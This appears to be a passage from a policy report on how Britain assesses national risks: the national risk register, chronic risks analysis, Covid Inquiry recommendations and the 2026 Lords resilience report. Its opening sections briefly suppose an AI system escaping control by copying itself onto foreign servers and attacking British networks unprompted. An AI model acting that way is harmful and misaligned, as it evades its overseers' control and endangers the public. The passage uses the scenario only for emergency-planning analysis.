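Officials class AI as a chronic risk on the grounds that it has a continuing effect on many other risks. They argued in the UK Government's analysis that the "systemic and enduring nature" of chronic risks makes the usual estimates of probability and impact less effective. If AI makes fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks worse, a planner would learn very little from a single score for AI. A separate entry might also count the same cyberattack twice. It makes more sense for the people who already plan for cyberattacks to consider what AI changes.

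This argument works well for most of the harm AI is likely to do in the next few years. The objection is that some AI disasters would be sudden, and classifying AI as a chronic risk leaves them without an emergency scenario, an owner or a plan.

The point about scenarios needs some qualification, since the science department has written several, and they may be good. But they are in another register and don't share a matrix with pandemics and blackouts, so ministers can't easily compare them with those risks. The science department presumably owns its own list, but Jarvis didn't say in the answer who would take charge if one of the scenarios happened.

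The strongest reason to think AI could have an acute entry is that officials class climate change as a chronic risk, yet the register has acute entries for heatwaves and floods. AI could likewise stay in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* while the register included an entry for a sudden loss of control over AI. Such an event would also meet the government's definition of an acute risk.

The register already includes risks whose likelihood is uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the official likelihood of a widespread digital outage as anything from 1% to over 25%, and the impact as anything from moderate to catastrophic. Officials might still reply that they can't put a sensible likelihood on losing control of an AI system. In the letter that Burnham cited in November, the AI Security Institute said that AI capabilities could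 advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but that this remained "highly uncertain". Ord's estimate for AI, 1 in 10 over a century, comes to about 0.5% over five years, which would score 2. If his estimate is a hundred times too high, the risk would score 1, like many risks already on the matrix.

A better reply is that "loss of control" is too vague to plan for. Local responders can't do much with an entry about an AI system somewhere that has stopped obeying people. Officials would have to choose a specific scenario, such as a system that copies itself onto servers in several countries and uses them to attack British networks. They might choose badly, as they did with SARS, and prepare for the wrong event.

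It is also hard to know what the plan would contain. In September 2026 the government rejected a proposal by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones for a legal power to shut down an AI system in an emergency. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing it abroad. This is probably true of a model running on foreign servers. But Britain has a pandemic scenario even though it can't stop an outbreak in another country. If the government can't switch off a dangerous system, it needs to work out in advance what else it would do.

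### An AI-assisted attack on a water company

The 2026 register has an entry for a cyberattack on water infrastructure. In this scenario, according to Infosecurity Magazine, an attacker gets into the systems that run a water company's equipment and installs destructive software, leaving the company unable to monitor or control the equipment. Recovery could take several months. The scenario has an impact score of 3, a band that includes up to 200 deaths, and a likelihood of 5–25% over two years.

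If the attackers used AI to find the weaknesses and write the software, the present classification would require the department that owns the water entry to provide evidence of how AI makes the attack worse. The department might conclude that AI has raised the likelihood from 6% to 24%, but both figures fall in the same band, so the score would not change. The evidence would appear in the full classified assessment but not on the matrix.

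The *Chronic Risks Analysis* has a similar example for organisations to practise on. In it, AI-designed ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, makes attacks more frequent and severe, and firms can't hire enough people to defend themselves. Planners then imagine how this might develop over up to twenty years. A water company could use the exercise to decide how many engineers to train, but not to work out whom to call on the night of an attack.

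If AI let the same attackers hit ten water companies in one week, and each attack caused up to 200 deaths, the total could reach 2,000, which is in the top band. The outcome could be even worse because the companies would all need the same tankers and bottled water. The guide warns that the normal response may be overwhelmed when an outage affects hundreds of thousands of customers or lasts for weeks.

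If the register had an acute AI entry, officials could write this wider attack as a separate scenario. The science department might be responsible for it, and the plan would deal with questions that a water department can't answer alone, such as how to reach the model's developer at night, whether the developer could cut off the attackers' accounts, and who decides which networks to disconnect if the attack keeps changing.

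Part of this work would duplicate what exists. The register already has an entry for a failure of the water supply from other causes, and officials raised its impact score to 5 in 2026. A plan for supplying water to a large population is useful whether a person, an AI system or a burst main caused the shortage. The case for a separate entry is therefore fairly weak for attacks in which AI is only a tool, and officials could instead add a larger variant to the existing cyber entry. The matter is somewhat urgent because the National Cyber Security Centre has said Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The register also assesses attacks over a two-year period.

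The case for a new entry is stronger if an AI system carries out the attack without being told to. There would be no human attacker whose intent officials could assess, so they might treat it as an accident. They would then judge its likelihood over five years instead of two, which could raise the score from 3 to 4 with no change in the danger. The response would differ too, because there would be nobody for police to arrest and no hostile government for diplomats to threaten.

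### Coverage by name and coverage by scale

A hazard can be in the register by name while its worst versions are missing. The two hazards compare as follows:

| | Engineered pathogens | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Named in an official risk document | Yes, as biological attack and engineering biology | Yes, since 2023 |
| Acute scenario | Yes, within wider entries | Only as something that worsens other risks |
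| Scenario for the distinctive danger | No sign of one for an engineered pandemic | Loss of control, in the science department's register |
| Catastrophic scale | Top impact score, with no distinction above about 1,000 deaths | None for AI itself |

Adding an AI entry would not by itself fix the bottom row, because officials would still leave out the most extreme scenarios and use the same capped scale. If campaigners got AI into the register, the new entry could easily be a moderate cyber incident relabelled as an AI risk.

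By December 2026, the biosecurity and AI requests stood as follows:

| Request | Position | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare for releases worse than natural pandemics | A generic pandemic scenario, entries for attacks and a funded strategy | Adopted in part |
| One body responsible for all biological threats | Cabinet Office coordination, with departments still owning the risks | Replaced by something else |
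| Screening of DNA orders | Voluntary guidance | Adopted in part |
| Track AI progress, hire technical staff and support safety research | The AI Security Institute | Adopted |
| Keep AI out of nuclear command | A promise of human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Adopted in part |
| National reporting of AI incidents | Under consideration | Unanswered |
| Preparation for AI emergencies | More cyber defence and new cyber scenarios; other preparations announced without details | Adopted in part |
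| Loss-of-control scenarios in the national register, which an MP suggested | Scenarios in the science department's register | Replaced by something else |

The researchers deserve little credit for the new pandemic scenario, since officials say they changed it because of Covid-19. AI has not caused a disaster on that scale, and a register that relies on precedent will probably be slow to give AI an emergency entry until it does.

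## British reviews and renewed proposals, 2024 to 2026

By the end of 2023 ministers had refused to create an independent institute and had appointed a Head of Resilience instead of a Chief Risk Officer. The public inquiry into Covid-19 reopened both questions in July 2024, when its chair, the former judge Heather Hallett, published her first report. Her evidence was much better than that of the Cambridge and Oxford researchers, who by 2020 had interviewed about a dozen officials. Hallett could compel people to hand over documents and testify on oath, and her team obtained more than 200 witness statements and identified over 18,000 relevant documents.

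### What the Covid-19 Inquiry recommended

Hallett wrote in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" and that there were "fatal strategic flaws" in its assessment of risks. NHS Providers (2024), which represents NHS trusts, listed the five flaws she found:

- Officials relied too much on one scenario, pandemic influenza.
- They planned to deal with the effects of a disease, not to stop it spreading.
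- They gave too little thought to how one emergency can set off another.
- They did not appreciate long-term risks and what these do to vulnerable people.
- They did not connect the assessment of a risk closely enough to the plan for it.

In 2020, Hilton, Ord and Belfield had criticised the dependence on influenza. They had also complained that nobody outside a department checked its plans and that officials relied too heavily on information from inside government. Hallett put more weight than they did on preventing the spread of disease, on linked emergencies, and on people who suffer most because they are already poor or ill.

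One of her findings shows how relying on a single scenario harms planning. She criticised the lack of a test, trace and isolate system that could expand quickly. In the influenza scenario, officials assumed that countermeasures would fail, so a tracing system would have looked pointless. In the emerging-disease scenario, they assumed 2,000 casualties, few enough for a small team to trace. Neither scenario gave planners a reason to design a national tracing system, but a scenario for a disease between the two would have.

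A worst case can also mislead ministers once an emergency has begun. Mark Sedwill, Cabinet Secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry that the government was slow to act partly because it focused on whether the reasonable worst case would happen rather than on what was likely, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. The researchers, by contrast, thought the worst cases too mild. Using several scenarios would help with both problems, because ministers could compare the early evidence with each one.

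Hallett recommended that officials stop relying on single worst cases and assess "the range of each kind of risk", along with long-term risks, combined risks and the country's capacity to cope (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry Recommendations*). Taken literally, her recommendation would require a scenario for a disease that spreads like influenza and kills a large share of those it infects, which the researchers had called for in 2020. Hallett expected another pandemic in the near to medium future, possibly one more transmissible and more lethal. But she did not recommend a time horizon, a lower likelihood threshold or a longer impact scale. Officials could add a second, milder influenza scenario and reasonably claim to have followed her advice.

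Hallett proposed a more radical change than the researchers, who had wanted departments to keep owning their risks under stricter supervision. She wanted the government to abolish that arrangement for "whole-system" emergencies, which affect all of society, and to put the Cabinet Office in charge of them. Parliament would also establish a new independent body by law to assess how well prepared the country was and recommend what it needed. Ministers were to set up a temporary version within a year.

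Hallett wanted this body to judge the state's preparations. It would have resembled the National Extreme Risks Institute that Ord and colleagues proposed in 2021. Ord also wanted his institute to publish its own assessment of extreme risks and look for dangers that no minister was responsible for, but Hallett listed neither of these duties.

### Expert panels instead of a statutory body

The government replied in January 2025 and published an update that July. In the update, the UK Government (2025) agreed that it needed more independent scrutiny, especially of the most complex risks, but did not consider a new statutory body necessary. It promised expert panels instead. The UK Resilience Academy, a government training body that opened in April 2025, would convene a panel for each whole-system risk in turn, chaired by someone from outside government. Each panel would read plans, interview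 officials and make recommendations. The government would publish the recommendations and what it had done about them, unless security prevented it.

This is more than ministers offered in 2023, when they said Parliament's existing committees were enough. The panels' independence is limited, however, because the Cabinet Office arranges audits of plans it partly owns. It instructs the Academy to convene the panels, and it now shares the lead on every whole-system risk with the responsible department. Unlike a panel, which disbands after reporting, a statutory body could choose which plans to examine and criticise a government that ignored it, and ministers would need Parliament's consent to abolish it.

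The panels will also examine only risks in the NSRA, so they would not review a catastrophe that officials had left out of it. Six published entries in the 2026 register have the top impact score, and at two reviews a year the panels would need three years to cover them.

The timetable has probably slipped as well. The government had said the panels would start work in April 2026. It held a pilot in December 2025, but in July 2026 the Cabinet Office was still planning to use lessons from the pilot "ahead of launching the full programme".

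The table compares Hallett's recommendations with the researchers' earlier requests and with what the government had done by July 2026.

| Hallett's recommendation | The researchers' earlier request | The government's action | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A range of scenarios for each risk | Scenarios for before and after precautions, and three groups of disease | A review of the NSRA's method, with changes from 2027 | Adopted in part |
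| Assessment of long-term risks | A longer horizon | The *Chronic Risks Analysis*, separate from the NSRA | Adopted in part |
| Assessment of the country's capabilities | Vulnerability assessment | An internal assessment of 23 response capabilities | Adopted in part |
| Red teams from outside the civil service | More red teaming, and later a team of six | A red team for the capabilities assessment, with support from the Government Office for Science | Adopted in part |
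| Cabinet Office leadership in place of lead departments | None; departments would keep their risks | Joint leadership by the Cabinet Office and the department | Replaced by something else |
| Published reports, with the costs and benefits of accepting each risk | Figures for the harm that remains after precautions | A yearly statement to Parliament | Replaced by something else |
| An independent statutory body | A risk unit reporting to Parliament, and later an institute | Expert panels | Replaced by something else |

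The yearly statement is a weak substitute for the reports Hallett recommended. In those reports, ministers would have had to publish the costs of accepting a risk and of acting on it, and say which advice they had rejected. In a statement, they can describe their progress and leave out the risks they have decided to accept. The government has nevertheless marked this recommendation "closed".

### How the Chronic Risks Analysis works

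In July 2025 the government published its first public analysis of chronic risks, written by the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science. They started with published research, which they tested with other officials and academics, then used existing government scenarios and workshops to imagine how each risk might develop. They also mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect each other, but did not score the risks. Each chapter describes the present situation, possible futures and examples of what people are doing about the risk.

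The UK Government lists 26 risks in the public version but has chapters on only 25. Officials were still reviewing their analysis of the other, end-to-end encryption, which keeps messages unreadable to everyone except the sender and recipient. Organised crime and drug-resistant infections, which officials had dropped from the register by 2023, both have chapters.

The paper sets no single time horizon. It describes the risks as medium to long term, and the longest period it specifies is in its instructions for a workshop. People from an organisation choose several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and write short scenarios in which the risks combine. They pick the most challenging scenario and work out its consequences after one year, two to three years, three to five years, and five to twenty years "and beyond". Finally, they choose three precautions to work on.

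The workshop suits extreme risks much better than the register in one way, because it has no likelihood threshold. The instructions recommend starting with a discussion in which "nothing is rejected as too improbable". They also warn that such groups tend to become too utopian or too dystopian, and suggest asking about the upside or the downside to change the direction of the discussion. That is sensible advice for a company planning its workforce, but asking a gloomy group about the upside could draw people away from the worst outcomes, which the researchers wanted somebody to study.

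Leaving out scores lets officials avoid false precision about risks like the decline of international institutions. However, plant pests and climate change each get a chapter, and a minister with money for only one of them can't tell from the analysis which could do more damage.

The *Chronic Risks Analysis* differs most from the NSRA in how the government responds to the risks listed. The Resilience Action Plan (UK Government, 2025), published the same day, says that a lead department plans for every risk in the NSRA. Chronic risks instead get "strategic, operational or policy changes", and the precautions the analysis gives as examples "may not represent current government policy". The classified version may be more definite, but the public cannot tell from the published one what the government has committed to doing.

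If a technology could become lethal in eight years and defences take six years to build, officials who waited until the danger came within the NSRA's horizon would start building a year late for an accident and four years late for an attack. A workshop held now could identify the danger two years before work on defences had to begin, but it would not oblige anyone to start that work.

The only firm link between the documents is the rule that owners of acute risks must show how chronic risks make them worse. This brings some long-term thinking into the NSRA, but owners still judge likelihood over two or five years, so a danger that will grow mainly after that has little effect on the score. The rule also does not help with a risk that has no entry.

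In 2022 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience asked for a horizon of 15 to 25 years for chronic risks that could be catastrophic or existential, and perhaps a separate register for them. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* meets part of this request, because it is a separate document and its workshops look about that far ahead. But it doesn't single out the risks that could be catastrophic, and its main effect is to move long-term dangers to a document for which departments have weaker duties. It also doesn't cover sudden global disasters, such as a huge volcanic eruption, because they are not chronic. Ministers intend to publish a new edition before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029.

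### Changes to the NSRA and the Cabinet Office

Officials now update the NSRA several times a year and reassess each risk as often as new evidence requires, instead of revising everything on one cycle as they did before. The January 2025 register was the first public edition to follow this system, which largely meets the 2021 Lords committee's request for annual reassessments and more frequent ones for fast-changing risks. However, the more frequent assessments do not look further ahead. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office still gave the horizon as two to five years.

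Outside experts have a larger role than before. In its action plan, the UK Government said that eight standing panels, each with an independent chair, challenge the NSRA's assessments. But in its update on the Covid-19 recommendations, published the same month, it said it had set up only five and expected the other three by early 2026.

The government also began working with the Royal Academy of Engineering to pilot the impact-and-preparedness method that the Academy had recommended in its review of the NSRA. It is unclear what the pilot has found. The researchers first asked for more than one scenario in 2020. Departments already have guidance on using extra scenarios, and the current review of the NSRA's method may make these more prominent from 2027.

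Officials and researchers use the word "vulnerability" differently. *Future Proof* used "vulnerability assessment" to mean an examination of the state's defences against a risk. Most of the government's recent work on vulnerability is about people. Its Risk Vulnerability Tool estimates how many people in an area are especially likely to suffer in a given emergency, such as those who depend on electrical medical equipment in a power cut. This helps local planners, but it doesn't show whether the country's plan for a power cut is adequate.

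The National Capabilities Assessment is much closer to what the researchers meant. In early 2026 officials examined 23 capabilities that the country would need in an emergency, and for the first time a red team challenged the results. The assessment is internal, so outsiders can't see which capabilities failed. Officials measured the capabilities against the national planning assumptions, which come from reasonable worst-case scenarios, so passing on all 23 would not show that Britain could cope with a disaster ten times as large.

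The main change in accountability is that the Cabinet Office now jointly leads on whole-system risks. For some of these risks, it co-chairs a board with the responsible department, and these boards now meet more often and examine plans in more depth. It has also written an internal plan for each catastrophic risk, including roughly when it would take over the response. In a national blackout, for example, the energy department would focus on restoring power with the electricity system operator, other departments would deal with hospitals and schools, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate everyone.

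This gives the centre of government a reason to read departments' plans, which it lacked before Covid-19. The UK Government argued that departments should stay in the lead because they have the expertise, contacts and day-to-day responsibility. That argument is convincing for a blackout but weaker for dangers that no department deals with from day to day, which are the ones the researchers worried about most.

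### Climate tipping points and calls for a watchdog

In 2024 the Institute for Public Policy Research, a London think tank, made a narrower proposal for a rapid security assessment of climate tipping points. These are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes in a way that is very hard to reverse. For example, an ice sheet that has started to collapse may keep collapsing even if the temperature stops rising.

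Climate tipping points fit badly into the government's two categories, chronic and acute risks. Warming is gradual, so officials would call it a chronic risk. But a large change in ocean currents could damage European harvests for decades, which is neither a gradual trend nor an event that emergency services can respond to and resolve. A separate assessment avoids this problem because nobody has to assign tipping points to one category.

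By July 2026, the government had published a similar assessment, though not necessarily because of this proposal. Its Nature Security Assessment examined how biodiversity loss and the collapse of ecosystems abroad could threaten Britain. According to the Cabinet Office, the assessors combined scientific evidence, security analysis and structured expert judgement, in which specialists give estimates under set rules. The government then commissioned three years of research on warning signs. The request is best graded as adopted in part, because the death of a rainforest would be both an ecosystem collapse and a climate tipping point, but the loss of an ice sheet would be only a tipping point.

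The assessment is also a useful precedent. Hargreaves told the Lords in 2020 that officials had left out a meteor strike because they could not meaningfully assess it. The collapse of a foreign ecosystem is also uncertain and has few past examples, but officials found a way to assess it without placing it on the matrix. They could use the same method for a very large eruption or an engineered pandemic.

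While the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published proposals on AI incidents and emergencies in 2024 and 2025, others kept asking for an independent body. In July 2026 a peer on the government's side told the Lords that a planned Defence Readiness Bill should create a watchdog "a bit like the Climate Change Committee", according to Westminster Brief's *Defence Readiness Bill*. The watchdog would monitor the country's preparations and report to Parliament every year. Browne and Rees had asked for much the same body in 2023. The peer was thinking mainly about defence. A defence watchdog may be easier to argue for, but it would not necessarily examine pandemics or volcanoes.

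### The Lords return to national resilience

The House of Lords appointed a National Resilience Committee on 27 January 2026, according to Hazards Forum (2026), which sent it evidence. Baroness Coussins chaired it, and its members included Lord Peach, a former head of the armed forces, and Lord Spellar, a former defence minister. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026) lists twelve members present at the hearing on 26 March. Martin Rees, who had helped bring about the 2021 inquiry, was not among them.

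Lord Harris, one of the witnesses that day, chairs the National Preparedness Commission. The commission said in written evidence, quoted in Verian's *National Resilience* (2026), that the risks facing Britain had worsened rapidly and that preparedness should be a "fundamental organising principle of all government activity". This request is much broader than the researchers' and harder to check, because an auditor can establish whether a department has a plan for a disease but not whether it treats preparedness as an organising principle.

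The House of Lords National Resilience Committee also questioned Roger Hargreaves, who had defended the two-year horizon in 2020 and was now Director of COBR, the Cabinet Office's crisis centre. He appeared with the Security Minister on 16 July, two days after the new register came out, according to the committee's *Upcoming events*.

The committee published *Are we ready? Building a culture of resilience* on 16 November. It called the government "complacent" and the country underprepared. The National's *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'* (2026) reports that the peers wanted a coherent resilience strategy within six months, a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, an annual statement by the Prime Minister, and information booklets for every household. LBC's *UK 'seriously underprepared' for emergencies and threats such as cyberattacks* adds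 that the peers wanted companies and public services to have a legal duty to test regularly how they would cope under stress.

Their main concern was a "polycrisis", in which several emergencies happen together or cause one another. Coussins gave the example of a cyberattack that cuts off power, which then stops transport and finally empties the shops. Suppose a national blackout has a 3% chance over five years and a water supply failure has a 10% chance. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both is only 0.3%. If a blackout also cuts off the water nine times out of ten, the chance of both is at least 2.7%, so a planner who reads the entries separately could underestimate it by a factor of nine.

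Officials have given this some attention. In its guide to the 2026 register, the UK government warns that a total power failure would quickly bring down water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications. The committee's criticism is more convincing for emergencies that have no common cause or that an enemy deliberately combines.

The peers also examined Britain's reliance on a small number of suppliers. According to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Warns UK Is Underprepared for Cyber Attacks*, they reported that nine companies supply 94.5% of the food sold in British shops, through 131 distribution hubs, and that about 90% of the world's supply of a key ingredient for penicillin-type antibiotics comes from China. Britain's last antibiotics factory closed in 2025. A shortage of antibiotics would do the same harm whether a war, a pandemic or an export ban caused it, so the government can reduce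 this weakness without knowing how likely any of the three is.

The right remedy depends on how large a disaster the government is preparing for. The committee recommended buying essential goods from more countries and making more medicines at home. If China stopped exporting, a second supplier in India might solve the problem. In a global catastrophe, India would need its own antibiotics, so only British stockpiles, and British factories that didn't rely on imported ingredients, would help. The government requires an eight-week reserve of certain medicines, and the committee asked ministers to check whether this would be enough in a prolonged disruption. It almost certainly would not be enough for the disasters the researchers had in mind.

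*Are we ready?* refers to "potentially catastrophic risks", but coverage of it focused mainly on cyberattacks, sabotage, hostile states and extreme weather. None of the widely reported recommendations would lengthen the register's horizon, lower its likelihood threshold or extend its impact scale. The 2021 committee had at least asked for fifteen-year assessments and a short list of very high-consequence risks.

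### A chief resilience officer and a Chief Risk Officer

According to *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report* (Raj, 2026), a chief resilience officer would support the proposed Cabinet minister. The officer would be at permanent secretary level, the rank of the civil servant who runs a department. The job title is similar to the Chief Risk Officer of the earlier proposals, but the role is different.

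| | Hilton, Ord and Belfield, 2020 | Ord and colleagues, 2021 | Lords committee, 2021 | Lords committee, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Head of an independent unit | Head of an office at arm's length from ministers | Head of an office outside the departments | Senior official supporting a Cabinet minister |
| Makes ministers responsible for particular risks | Yes | Yes | Not explicitly | No such power reported |
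| Checks departments' plans | Yes | Yes | Yes, by formal audit | No such power reported |
| Outside scrutiny | Parliament and an audit body, ideally | An independent institute and an oversight committee | Parliament, after ministers sign off the audits | A yearly statement by the Prime Minister |

The 2026 post looks more like a promotion for the Head of Resilience the government appointed in 2022 than like the Chief Risk Officer that researchers proposed. The promotion could still help, because an official can more easily get to see the health department's pandemic plan if they have the same rank as the person who runs the department. But if the plan were missing or inadequate, the chief resilience officer would report this to a minister who might prefer to keep it quiet, whereas the proposed Chief Risk Officer could have told Parliament.

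In evidence published by UK Parliament, one witness used the example of a novel pathogen to tell a select committee that somebody outside the department should oversee the people who own the risk, and that independent experts accountable to Parliament should scrutinise both. These are the three lines of defence from *Future Proof*. The witness said the committee had called for a chief risk officer, and added, "That has not happened." The 2026 design would strengthen the oversight inside government and leave the outside scrutiny to others.

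The Cabinet minister might do more for extreme risks than the officer would. A minister with no other job would be the obvious person to take on a danger that every department thinks is another's responsibility. The minister who now chairs the National Security Council's resilience committee has many other duties, and LBC reports that the peers thought the existing arrangements lacked "seniority". However, Oliver Letwin told the 2021 committee that a minister for resilience would lose arguments about money to the Chancellor. The annual statement would help a little, because the Prime Minister would have to defend the result in public.

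The title "Chief Resilience Officer" may cause confusion, since Britain already has five. They work in a trial scheme for local resilience forums, through which emergency services and councils plan together, and have no authority over government departments.

The government's first response committed it to very little. A Cabinet Office spokesperson thanked the committee for its report, "which we will carefully review", according to London Loves Business' *Lords warn 'government appears complacent' over national security*. The government also pointed to its Be Ready campaign, which advises households to keep food and water for emergencies, and to a large home defence exercise planned for 2027. Neither would create the minister, officer or strategy the committee requested, so those requests remain unanswered for now. The government took about three months to reply in full to the 2021 committee,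 and on the same schedule it would reply to this one in February 2027.
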